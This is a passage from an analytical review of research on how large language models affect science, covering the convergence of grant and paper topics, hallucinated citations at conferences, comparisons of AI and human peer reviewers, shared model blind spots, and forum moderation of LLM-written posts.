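Even after the correction, the yearly decline in both fields was more than three times as fast after 2022 as before. Neither change was statistically significant, but with only three years of data after 2022, the test could easily miss a real change. If the break is placed in 2023 instead, the faster decline in health sciences becomes significant, which Bekkerman and colleagues attribute to the time biomedical papers take to be published. The result depends heavily on the figures for 2025, so another year or two of data could confirm or overturn it. Their conclusion that LLMs have not yet changed the trend is well supported for computer science and mathematics but premature for medicine and biology.

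Other measures mostly continued their earlier trends. For example, the share of computer science papers with at least eight of nine standard sections rose from 5% to 30% over the decade, with no obvious break after 2022.

### Why the studies can both be right

Qian and colleagues compared grants containing more LLM text with grants containing less, while Bekkerman and colleagues averaged over whole disciplines, including authors who used no LLM. Such an average could easily hide a shift of five percentile points among heavy users. Narrowing could also be concentrated among some authors. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) examined 13,847 articles and found that, after 2022, abstracts by first authors at institutions in non-English-dominant countries became less novel relative to those from English-dominant countries. The study does not establish that LLMs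 caused this change.

The two studies also measured distance from different things. Qian and colleagues count a grant as distinctive if it is far from the previous year's awards. If a hundred researchers propose the same new idea, their proposals will all count as distinctive although they are nearly identical. Bekkerman and colleagues' measure would detect that convergence, but it could miss a case where new papers remain as far from each other as ever while each repeats something from an earlier year.

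Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) found some evidence of such repetition. In *More of the same?*, they searched about 26,000 full papers in eight fields for passages that closely resembled passages in papers from the previous five years. They compared each paper with the same number of earlier ones, so growth in the literature alone could not produce more matches. The share of text with a close match rose from an average of 0.43% in 2015–2020 to 1.34% in 2025, when a quarter of papers had at least one match.

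In 2025, Doron-Arad and Mossel found 1,310 matching pairs of papers among 7.2 million possible pairs. Bekkerman and colleagues measured topics by sampling 100,000 pairs of papers a year. At that rate, their sample would contain about 18 such matches, which would hardly change the average distance between papers.

An LLM judged that only 6% of the pairs of matching passages expressed essentially the same scientific idea, but the number of such pairs rose from an average of 26 a year in 2015–2020 to 139 in 2025. The increase in matching text began in 2021, before ChatGPT, so LLMs can't have started it. They may have sped it up, since they make conventional phrasing easier to produce.

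Finally, Qian and colleagues had only abstracts, whereas the other two studies used full papers. An applicant may make an unusual project sound familiar in the abstract and leave the explanation of what is unusual for the full proposal. If LLMs encouraged this, abstracts would converge more than the research does. Bekkerman and colleagues found that words typical of LLM writing are about twice as common in abstracts as in the rest of the paper. But the frequency of these words rose by almost the same proportion in both (128% and 131%), so LLM editing is not confined to abstracts.

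### AI methods and the range of topics

Both teams cite Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, but that study is mostly about AI as a research method rather than a writing assistant. Hao and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of 41.3 million natural science papers, published from 1980 to 2025, for research that used AI methods. They found 310,957, or 0.75%. Most used machine learning to analyse data, for instance to classify images. LLMs also appear among the methods, but the results for the most recent period are preliminary. A paper would not count as using AI just because ChatGPT had polished its prose.

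Researchers measured the range of topics in a sample of papers as the distance from the centre of the papers' embeddings to the furthest paper. This distance was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for other papers. One outlying paper can change this measure, but AI papers were also more concentrated on a second measure, which reflects how evenly papers are spread across topics.

Hao and colleagues write in their abstract that AI adoption shrinks the volume of topics scientists study by 4.63%. That is too strong, because they compared AI papers with non-AI papers, and fewer than one in a hundred papers were AI papers. Science as a whole would narrow only if researchers abandoned other topics to use AI, or if AI papers became a much larger share of the total. Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other than papers citing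 the same non-AI paper. They interpret this as many researchers working on one popular problem without building on each other's work.

The main reason for the concentration seems to be that machine learning needs data, so researchers use it where data are plentiful. An AI system can have the opposite effect when it supplies missing data. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins, which scientists otherwise have to determine by experiment. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15% to 40% after AlphaFold's release, relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. They have not yet seen a similar shift in early drug development.

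### Do safer projects attract more LLM use?

Qian and colleagues describe their findings as correlations, but *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (Kellogg Insight, 2026), a summary from the business school where several of them work, says that AI use shaped the ideas scientists pitched. The correlations could also arise because researchers who already plan a conventional project are more willing to let a model write it up.

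Comparing each researcher's grants with one another deals with part of this problem. If LLM users were simply more conventional scientists, the association should shrink in this comparison. It stayed about the same in the two NSF datasets and grew in the two NIH ones, so stable differences between researchers are unlikely to explain it.

The adjustment can't remove differences between one researcher's projects. Suppose a researcher submits a routine proposal (40th percentile for distinctiveness) and a bold one (60th percentile). If she writes the bold proposal herself and has a model draft the routine one, her LLM-assisted proposal will be 20 percentile points less distinctive than the other, even though the model changed none of her ideas. The routine project may also have more preliminary data and a better chance of NIH funding. Self-selection could then explain both the loss of distinctiveness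 and the funding advantage.

Another result from Qian and colleagues counts slightly against this explanation. If researchers used LLMs mainly for continuations of their earlier work, those proposals should be more similar to what they had proposed in the previous two years. The study found no detectable relationship between LLM use and this similarity. But a project can be new to the researcher and still be conventional for the agency, so this result counts against only one kind of self-selection.

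It is still plausible that LLMs cause some of the narrowing. In the metaphor experiment, people's ideas became more alike when a model suggested them, and the same may happen when researchers ask a model for a fundable project. Using a model only to polish a finished proposal probably has less effect, since rewriting barely changed the distinctiveness of the 2021 abstracts. Qian and colleagues' estimate of LLM use doesn't distinguish between these two uses.

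A change in NIH's rules may allow a better test. In July 2025, NIH announced that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicants' original work, while NSF encouraged applicants to disclose their use of AI. If LLMs make applications less distinctive, and NIH applicants cut back on them while NSF applicants did not, distinctiveness should recover at NIH relative to NSF. This test would work only if applicants obeyed the rule rather than hiding their use, and if no other change affected just one of the agencies. A university could run a more direct test by asking applicants for a short description of their project before they start writing, then offering an LLM assistant to a random subset of them. The early descriptions would show which projects were conventional from the start.

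## Does polished prose hide weak work?

Nobody can read every new paper or post closely, so readers look for quick signs of whether one is worth the time, such as the quality of the writing. Explaining something precisely takes effort and understanding, so good prose used to be some evidence, though never strong, that an author had thought carefully. With an LLM assistant, anyone can now produce good prose with little effort.

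Suppose 30 of every 100 papers are strong, and that 80% of the strong papers and 30% of the weak ones are fluently written. That makes 24 strong and 21 weak fluent papers, so the chance that a fluent paper is strong is

24 / (24 + 21) ≈ 53%.

Suppose 30% of papers are strong, and 80% of strong papers and 30% of weak ones are fluent. Fluency then multiplies the odds that a paper is strong by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. If everyone uses an assistant, and 95% of both strong and weak papers become fluent, fluency multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.95, or 1. A fluent paper then has a 30% chance of being strong, the same as a paper picked at random.

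No paper got worse in this example, but a reader with time for 20 papers who chose only fluent ones used to find about 11 strong papers and now finds 6. Finding 11 would now require reading about 36. On the other hand, this reader used to skip six strong papers because they were clumsily written, and those now have about the same chance of being read as the others.

### Complex writing and publication

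In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for this change in 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 676,000 from SSRN (social sciences and law) and 221,000 from bioRxiv (biology). They estimated LLM use from the wording of each abstract, much as Qian and colleagues did for grants, and counted an author as an adopter from the first abstract whose estimate passed a threshold.

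After authors adopted LLMs, their output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, relative to similar authors who had not. The gains were largest for researchers who probably write English as a second language. These figures may be too high, because someone who posts more papers has more chances to cross the threshold for being counted as an adopter, so a productive period can be mistaken for an effect of adoption. But even a smaller increase means more papers for reviewers to read.

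Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of the writing with the Flesch Reading Ease score,

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word),

and reversed its sign, so that long words and sentences raise the result. As a rough measure of quality, they checked whether preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of LLM use, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. This reversal appeared in all three repositories and in reviewers' scores for the 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. It also appeared when they measured promotional language instead of complexity.

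The example above explains why complex prose might stop being a sign of quality, but not why it would become a sign of weak work. One possible reason is that complexity in LLM-assisted papers partly reflects how much of the text the model wrote. If authors with weaker results leave more of the writing to the model, papers with complex prose will be rejected more often, even though the model did not affect the science. The study could not rule this out because it did not randomly assign authors to use an LLM.

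Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex LLM-generated language often disguises weak contributions. Their data show that complexity is no longer a sign of merit in LLM-assisted papers, but not that it fools reviewers. If it did, reviewers would have accepted the complex LLM-assisted papers more often, but they accepted them less often. They apparently noticed the weaknesses or disliked prose that sounded like a model's. People who only skim, including most forum readers, are probably more likely to be misled. Reviewers mainly lose time. Mathijs De Vaan, who led the study, says in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* that reviewers have more articles to evaluate and that weaker ones now "look really good on the outside".

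Complexity is also a poor measure of good writing. Clear writers often use short words and sentences, which lower the complexity score, so the study provides little evidence on whether clear writing is still a useful sign of good work.

### A wider range of sources

The study's results on citations are more encouraging. Adopters became 11.9% more likely to cite books, although this effect was not statistically significant on SSRN. Relative to non-adopters, they also shifted toward works that were about 0.4 years newer and slightly less cited. If assistants only recommended famous papers, the works adopters cited should have become more heavily cited.

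Reading habits changed in the same direction after Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to Bing search in February 2023. Compared with visitors who reached arXiv from Google, those from Bing began to open books 26.3% more often. They also began to open newer and less-cited papers. This comparison doesn't rely on detecting LLM text, but many of the Bing visitors presumably never used the chatbot.

However, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found signs of the opposite. In papers that cited nonexistent works, even the genuine references favoured more productive and more highly cited authors than the references in comparable papers did. Both findings can be true, because a new and little-cited paper may have a famous author. Zhao and colleagues' finding also covers only papers whose authors had failed to check their references, and those authors may rely on a model's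 suggestions more than most. De Vaan's team acknowledged that they could not judge whether the wider range of citations was appropriate.

### AI reviewers and rewritten papers

AI reviewers seem easier to impress than human ones. Baumann and colleagues found that automatically rewriting papers raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, although the science was no better. The rewriting also made the papers more alike, so a conference that relied on such reviewers would reward authors for adopting a common style. They did not test whether human reviewers would also score the rewritten papers higher.

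### References to papers that don't exist

LLMs sometimes invent plausible references, often called hallucinated citations, and authors don't always check them. Whether an argument is weak can be a matter of opinion, but anyone can look up whether a cited paper exists, so these references offer a simple test of whether reviewers notice an error in a fluent paper.

GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 invented or badly garbled references in 53 papers, or 1.1% of those scanned. At least three people had reviewed each paper, and according to *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026), the conference had told reviewers to flag hallucinations. Some could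 be spotted without a search, such as one paper's citation of work by "Firstname Lastname and Others".

The true share is probably higher, since GPTZero says it found hundreds of such references and lists only 100. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) estimate that about one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers has at least two references that are probably invented. They counted works that don't exist and author lists that are substantially wrong, but ignored small errors such as a wrong year. Their estimate may include some false alarms because it comes from an automated search, whereas GPTZero's staff checked each reference on its list.

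GPTZero scanned 300 ICLR 2026 submissions before the conference had chosen which to accept. Esau, Shmatko and colleagues report in *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions* that 50 of them had at least one invented reference, most of which the reviewers had missed. The 300 may not be typical of the nearly 20,000 submissions, so this rate of one in six may not hold for the rest. ICLR later rejected every paper in which its organizers confirmed an invented reference. It rejected 779 submissions, or about 4%, for rule violations of all kinds. Authors withdrew another 5,042, some of which may also have had invented references.

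More than half of GPTZero's 50 papers had an average rating of 3.0 or lower, and only five had a rating of 5 or higher. Human reviews at the conference averaged a little over 4. So most reviewers thought poorly of the papers even though they overlooked the false references. But two of the papers had an average rating of 8, which would almost certainly have been enough for acceptance.

Invented references are becoming more common. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found them in 20 papers (0.28%) from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and in 275 papers (2.59%) in 2025. In biomedicine, a *Lancet* study described in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) found them in one in 2,828 papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. The *Lancet* study's rates are lower partly because it checked only references with a standard identifier.

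Zhao and colleagues provide the best evidence that LLMs are responsible for invented references. They searched databases for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some genuine references fail to match because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases, so they used the failure rate before LLMs as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025, this excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. It was larger in papers with more signs of LLM writing. Most affected papers contained only a few invented references. Of the invented references in bioRxiv preprints that journals later published, 85.3% remained in the published version.

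These errors are easy to miss because many authors copy references without checking them. In a survey of 94 researchers reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 41.5% said they did this with formatted references.

### Does a false reference mean that the paper is weak?

The NeurIPS board told Goldman that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. For example, an author might have given an LLM a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. That fits many items on GPTZero's list, which name a real paper but give the wrong authors.

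*machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, replies that authors who don't check an LLM's references either don't understand its errors or don't prioritize accuracy. Machine learning researchers can hardly be unaware of those errors, so in the post's view, a false reference is a reason to doubt the authors' care elsewhere.

The evidence partly supports the blog post. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected. Moderators do not systematically check references, but by August 2025 the rate of invented references was 4.5 times as high in these manuscripts as in accepted ones. False references therefore tend to accompany other problems, as the low ratings at ICLR also suggest, but a paper with an invented reference in its background section can still contain a correct proof.

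### What conferences and repositories have done

ICLR's check began with software that compared references with databases and the web. The software raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper and authors could appeal. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) went further and rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted for its 2026 conference, after a final check found references to works that don't exist.

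Authors who post unchecked LLM output on arXiv, such as invented references, now risk a one-year suspension (CERN Courier, 2026). ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires every paper for its 2027 conference to include a section on AI use.

These checks cost little. Russinovich and colleagues scanned one conference for about four cents a paper. But the checks catch only the easiest errors. A real reference that does not support the claim it is cited for will pass, and Zhao and colleagues think this kind of error is more common. To find it, someone has to read the cited work.

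The NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view rather than report results, let authors use AI for copy-editing but required them to write the paper substantially themselves. The track's chairs write in NeurIPS (2026) that AI text is "often slick" but can depart from what the authors meant, which leaves reviewers to do the checking. They rejected 178 of 969 submissions, mainly because a detector had flagged large parts of the text. Another 123 authors or teams had to provide evidence, such as earlier drafts, that the ideas were their own. Drafts take more work to produce than fluent prose, so they may be a better sign of an author's effort, although a model can write a false draft too.

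### The case for polishing

Clear writing can also expose weak work. A confusing paragraph may hide a missing step because readers assume the failure to follow is their own. If an assistant states the same argument plainly, the gap is easier to see. Assistants also fix the rough English that used to make readers give up on a good argument on the first page.

Kusumegi and colleagues offer some support for the point about rough English. Before LLMs, reviewers may have favoured complex writing partly because it came from fluent speakers, which would make it an unfair as well as imperfect sign of quality. The large increase in output among likely second-language writers suggests that language had been holding them back, though it doesn't show that the additional papers were good. Kusumegi and colleagues also warn that editors who can no longer rely on the writing may rely on an author's reputation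 or institution instead, which would hurt many of the same writers.

There is less evidence that polishing exposes errors. The drop in complaints about clarity at ICLR could mean that papers are easier to follow, but reviewers' use of LLMs could also explain it. Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can make a paper more readable but argue that the loss of variety would still be a problem.

To test this directly, researchers could show some reviewers papers with known flaws in their original wording, show others a polished version, and count how many in each group find each flaw. None of these studies did that. It would also help to include a third version in which a model drafted the argument from the author's notes. Polishing may make a missing step easier to see, but a model drafting the text may cover the gap with a plausible sentence that the author never thought through.

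## Do machine-written reviews catch errors that people miss?

A community might accept some repetition between reviewers if language models found serious errors that people overlook. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 2026) looked for such errors in 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, which had published the original human reviews. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed the early version of each paper that the human reviewers had seen. The models could open the supplementary files and code, and could search the web except for the publisher's sites.

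Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from the human and AI reviews of papers close to their own specialities. They judged whether each criticism was correct, how much it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported |
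|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The models made more mistakes than the best human reviewers, but more of their correct criticisms were important. On the combined measure, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human was statistically significant.

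Part of that lead may come from the instructions, which allowed the models at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers averaged 8.8. Kim, Yoon and colleagues consider this a stricter test for the models, but a reviewer limited to five points will leave out the trivial ones. In total, the best human reviewers made about twice as many fully useful criticisms as GPT-5.2. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they rated GPT-5.2's at least as good as the best human review 48.6% of the time.

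### What one AI review adds

About 26% of the models' criticisms matched nothing that any human reviewer had raised. The scientists rated 82% of these as correct, and 48% as correct, significant and well supported. An average AI review contained 4.2 criticisms, so it gave the authors about

4.2 × 0.26 × 0.48 ≈ 0.5

fully useful criticisms that no human reviewer had made, or one for every two papers. It also contained about 0.7 incorrect criticisms. Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious the missed problems are and how quickly authors can dismiss a wrong complaint.

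The models were most useful for laborious checks. GPT-5.2 found that a physics paper's text and algorithm didn't make clear how to calculate a central formula, and it used the submitted code to show why this mattered. The scientist who rated this criticism was impressed, because routinely reading the code would take too much time. The models also caught statistical mistakes and contradictions between sections.

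The most common weakness of the machine-written reviews was that they did not account for a field's normal practices. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper from CERN for leaving out details that outsiders would need to repeat the analysis, although CERN normally keeps such material internal. The reviews also reported material as missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that an air pollution study had not corrected a known bias, but the paper included an equation for that correction.

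Models raise far more problems when they aren't limited to five. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found a median of 36 concerns in GPT's reviews and 11 in human reviews. GPT's reviews included more of a human reviewer's concerns than another human's review did, but most of this advantage disappeared after adjusting for length. In *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 missed few of the concerns that humans raised about 20 computer architecture drafts, and it added many more, some of which were probably valid. A long list like this is useful to authors when they are free to ignore most of the concerns.

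### One AI reviewer or three

To measure repetition, Kim, Yoon and colleagues paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. Both criticisms were the same complaint about the same part of the paper in 3.4% of pairs from two human reviewers, 5.1% of pairs from a human and a model, and 20.9% of pairs from two models.

These figures show why one AI reviewer has little effect on a panel's variety. The table gives their average over the three pairs in a three-reviewer panel.

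| Panel | Average share of matching criticisms |
|---|---|
| Three people | 3.4% |
| Two people and one model | 4.5% |
| One person and two models | 10.4% |
| Three models | 20.9% |

The first model can overlap only with people, and it repeats them about as rarely as they repeat each other. Adding a second model creates one pair of models, and adding a third creates two more pairs. The overlap between a human and a model, in the second row, is uncertain, and the true figure could be anywhere from 0.3% to 9.0%.

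The sixfold gap between pairs of models and pairs of people partly reflects list length. Two identical lists of four criticisms produce 4 matches among 16 pairs, or 25%, while two identical lists of nine produce 9 among 81, or 11%. The models' lists were about half as long as the human ones, so their share of matching pairs could be twice as high, though not six times, even if they repeated each other no more than people do.

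A second human reviewer raised 25.8% of the first reviewer's criticisms, and a single AI model raised 27.1%. Three models together raised 46.3%, although they commented on the same parts of the paper 83.0% of the time. Authors with only AI reviews from three models would therefore hear about most of the passages a person would comment on, but would miss about half of the person's criticisms.

### An extra review for 22,977 papers

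*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, that added AI reviews without replacing any human reviewers. Each of the 22,977 papers sent for full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside its human reviews.

In a survey afterwards, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews better than the human ones at identifying technical errors, according to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026). The computational biologist Heng Li notes in *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026) that authors preferred the AI reviews in more categories than they preferred the human ones. They named poor judgment of the big picture, nitpicking and excessive length as the AI reviews' main weaknesses.

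The survey measured opinions and did not establish how many of the reported errors were real. Journals usually require authors to answer reviews point by point, but AAAI did not require this for the AI review. Li expects authors to like AI reviews less when they must answer every complaint, and describes an AI review with more than 30 bullet points. No study has yet tested Li's expectation in an ordinary journal review.

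### Better than paid experts?

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared a newer model with unusually good human reviewers. They used 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before authors submit them to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the human review they received as high or very high quality.

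Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, and GPT-5.5 compared those reviews with the 134 human ones. King and Worthington counted a win only if GPT-5.5 chose the same review whichever came first. The AI review won 132 comparisons, and the other two had no consistent winner. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that three former journal editors, who did not know which reviews came from a model, chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments.

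Li objects that AI models reason in similar ways, so one model's approval of another's review is weak evidence. Li also considers approval from the editors, who had not read the papers, weak evidence, because nobody can assess a review's scientific depth without reading the paper as closely as its authors or reviewers have.

King and Worthington's checks answer part of the first objection. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage when the researchers compared only reviews of similar length, and when they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. So neither length nor style explains the result. But GPT-5.5 and Claude may also agree about what makes a criticism good. If both overvalue requests for extra documentation, rewriting the human reviews won't reveal it.

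The second objection has only a partial answer. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that GPT-5.5 repeated the comparison with the full manuscript and still chose the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. But this judge was again a model, and no human judge in the study both read the paper and compared the two reviews.

An audit of factual claims is better evidence because it depends less on taste. It found 57 errors in 1,039 assessments of claims in the AI reviews (5.5%) and 152 in 956 for the human reviews (15.9%). A claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. So the audit would catch a false complaint that an analysis was missing, but it could miss a demand that no specialist would make.

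In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, Erz (2026) also objects that an LLM generated the criteria for comparing the reviews, that the editors may not have been experts on the papers' topics, and that most of the papers were quantitative. King and Worthington did consult experts about the criteria. They disclosed a conflict of interest, since they run rapidPeer, but their result is not very favorable to the service.

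Other comparisons have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite two studies. In one, of 119 *BMJ Open* articles, people raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the other, of 40 cardiology manuscripts, two editors preferred AI reviews on five of seven criteria. Li cites a study in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. Li concludes that authors and reviewers generally prefer human reviews, but the results of the AAAI-26 survey, by far the largest of these studies, suggest the opposite.

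### Are newer models more accurate?

In the Nature-family study, models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers, while King and Worthington found that models made only about a third as many errors as people. Opus 4.8 is newer than the models in the Nature-family study, which may explain some of the difference. The papers reviewed also differed. The Nature-family papers often came with large supplementary files in which a model could lose track of something. Specialists also judged the criticisms of those papers against their field's standards, which is more demanding than checking them against the manuscript.

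Kim, Yoon and colleagues also built an automatic version of their test, in which a model takes the place of the scientists. It measures what share of the best human criticisms a new AI reviewer also raises. With a limit of five criticisms, Claude Opus 4.7 raised 39.0% of them and Opus 4.5 raised 38.4%, while GPT-5.4 raised 26.6% and GPT-5.2 raised 32.3%. When GPT-5.4 could make up to fifteen criticisms, its share rose to 42.3%, a larger change than the difference between generations of either model.

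A model can score low even if its other criticisms are right. By the same automatic test, 93.8% of GPT-5.4's criticisms were correct, significant and well supported when it was limited to five. It seems to be more selective than GPT-5.2, not simply worse. These results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

### Planting known errors

Researchers can avoid the disagreement about judges by deliberately inserting errors into papers and counting how many each reviewer finds. Brian and colleagues did this with clinical trials in a study posted on the medical preprint site medRxiv in October 2026. Gomenyuk's (2026) article in the Russian science magazine *N + 1*, *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, reports that LLMs were better than people at finding methodological errors, and that Claude Opus 5.5 reached 99%.

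That leaves little room for improvement on errors of this kind. It also suggests that results from the 2025 models understate what current models can do, though the two tasks are too different to compare directly. Li agrees that AI is good at spotting errors but argues that the test has little in common with ordinary reviewing in the life sciences. A planted error has a definite location and a known correction. Reviewers also have to judge whether an experiment answers the right question, or whether a result matters.

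A detection rate is useful only alongside a false-alarm rate, the share of sound papers in which the reviewer reports an error anyway. Suppose 10 of 100 trial reports contain a serious error and a model catches 99% of them. If it also raises a false alarm on 5% of the 90 sound reports, about 69% of its warnings are right, since

9.9 / (9.9 + 4.5) ≈ 0.69.

If its false-alarm rate were 30%, only 27% of its warnings would be right, and readers might soon ignore them. In the two studies of real papers, the share of criticisms that were incorrect ranged from about 5% for Opus 4.8 to 18% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. These figures give some idea of how often models produce unfounded criticisms, but they are not false-alarm rates, because a sound paper can receive several wrong criticisms or none.

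### When models miss the same things

Two models can share a blind spot by overlooking the same error or by making the same false claim. The Nature-family study allows a rough estimate of how often models overlook the same things. A single model raised 36.3% of the human criticisms that the scientists had rated as correct, significant and well supported. If three models missed such criticisms independently, together they would raise

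1 − (1 − 0.363)³ ≈ 74%.

Together, the three models raised 59.2% of the problems, almost exactly what two independent models would raise, even though the three came from different companies. They may have fallen short of three independent models partly because some problems are hard for any reviewer to spot.

False claims are more dangerous when models share them, because agreement looks like confirmation. Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong, their errors are independent, and each question has four equally likely wrong answers. Both models will be right on 64% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 1%, so when they agree, they are wrong less than 2% of the time.

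Now suppose that they are both wrong on 10% of questions, and that they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. They will both be right on 70% of questions and share a wrong answer on 6%, so about 8% of their agreements will be wrong, although each model is as accurate as before. (These rates are illustrations.)

The overlap figures from Kim, Yoon and colleagues combine correct and incorrect criticisms, so we can't get the real rate from them. But the scientists found that models repeatedly failed in the same ways, especially by misjudging a field's norms. If reviews from three models include a demand that CERN physicists publish their internal files, an editor from another field may treat it as three independent complaints.

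### A field with one AI referee

*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) examines mathematically what happens when one model decides which papers enter the literature. Suppose a question has two answers and the model gives the wrong one. A share s of papers repeat the model's answer because their authors relied on it. The rest are original research, and a share q of those are right. As referee, the model accepts every paper that agrees with its answer, but accepts a paper that disagrees only with probability r. Readers then believe whichever answer most of the accepted papers support.

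The accepted papers that are right make up r(1 − s)q of all submissions. Those that are wrong make up 1 − (1 − s)q. The right answer wins if the first quantity is larger, which means that

s < 1 − 1/(q(1 + r)).

If 80% of original papers are right and the referee accepts papers that disagree with the model as readily as those that agree (r = 1), the field can overcome the model's error as long as fewer than 37.5% of papers repeat it. If the referee accepts only half of the dissenting papers, the limit falls to about 17%. If it accepts fewer than a quarter, the error persists even when no author uses the model. For example, at r = 0.2, 100 original papers would produce 16 accepted papers with the right answer and 20 with the wrong one.

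This result assumes that a correct dissenting paper is no more likely to persuade the referee than an incorrect one. A good AI reviewer could rerun the code or check the proof, which would give correct papers an advantage. The result also depends on the referee being able to exclude papers. A second model would help only if it were often right where the first was wrong, and the blind spots that different companies' models share make that less likely.

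### Training AI reviewers on AI reviews

Blind spots could grow if developers train new models on reviews written by older ones. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They trained it on official ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2023 and had it review papers from 2024. They then trained four successors on 2024 reviews, with the model's own reviews making up 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of each training set, and had each successor review the same 2,000 held-out papers.

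The successor trained only on AI reviews gave a narrower range of scores than the one trained only on official reviews. It rated 11.2% of papers a 3 and 40.0% a 6, while the other successor gave those ratings to 20.1% and 33.4%. Its reviews of different papers were also about 5% less varied by an embedding measure. Most of that loss already appeared when a third of the training reviews came from the model.

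Ho and colleagues also report that repeated reviews of the same paper became about 11% more similar. That figure is the drop in the average distance between the reviews' embeddings, from 0.159 to 0.142. Expressed as embedding similarity, the same change is an increase of only about 2%, from 0.841 to 0.858.

Models with earlier exposure to AI reviews lost more variety when a second round of training included AI reviews again. When the second round used only official reviews, the earlier exposure made little difference to the variety of their reviews. This suggests that enough human reviews can prevent the loss from building up, at least over two rounds. Ho and colleagues also tried to restore variety by adjusting the trained model's internal activity. This recovered some variety across papers, but repeated reviews of the same paper became even more alike.

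A small model trained only on reviews may lose variety more easily than a large one trained on many kinds of text. Developers can also filter out AI reviews if they can recognize them. But the experiment's lowest nonzero exposure was 33%, not far from Pangram's estimate of 21% for ICLR 2026, and the official reviews that Ho and colleagues used as their human baseline may already have included some AI reviews.

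## What have alignment forums seen and decided?

On LessWrong and the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, members vote on posts, and the votes add up to a score called karma. Moderators control which posts appear, so they have had to decide how much LLM text to accept. No study has yet measured whether the arguments on either site have become more alike. The evidence from the forums is the moderators' rules, the reasons they gave, and anecdotes from users.

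### From added value to labels

In 2024 the writer Gwern suggested in *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* that LessWrong require users to improve LLM text before posting it, unless they post it as a sample of what a model writes. LessWrong adopted a similar rule in 2025. Established users could have an LLM help with their writing if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the result and spent at least one minute per 50 words. First-time writers could not use any LLM text.

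Under the 2025 rule, authors were also supposed to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators later admitted that this amounted to a ban on LLM writing, which they enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on everyone else.

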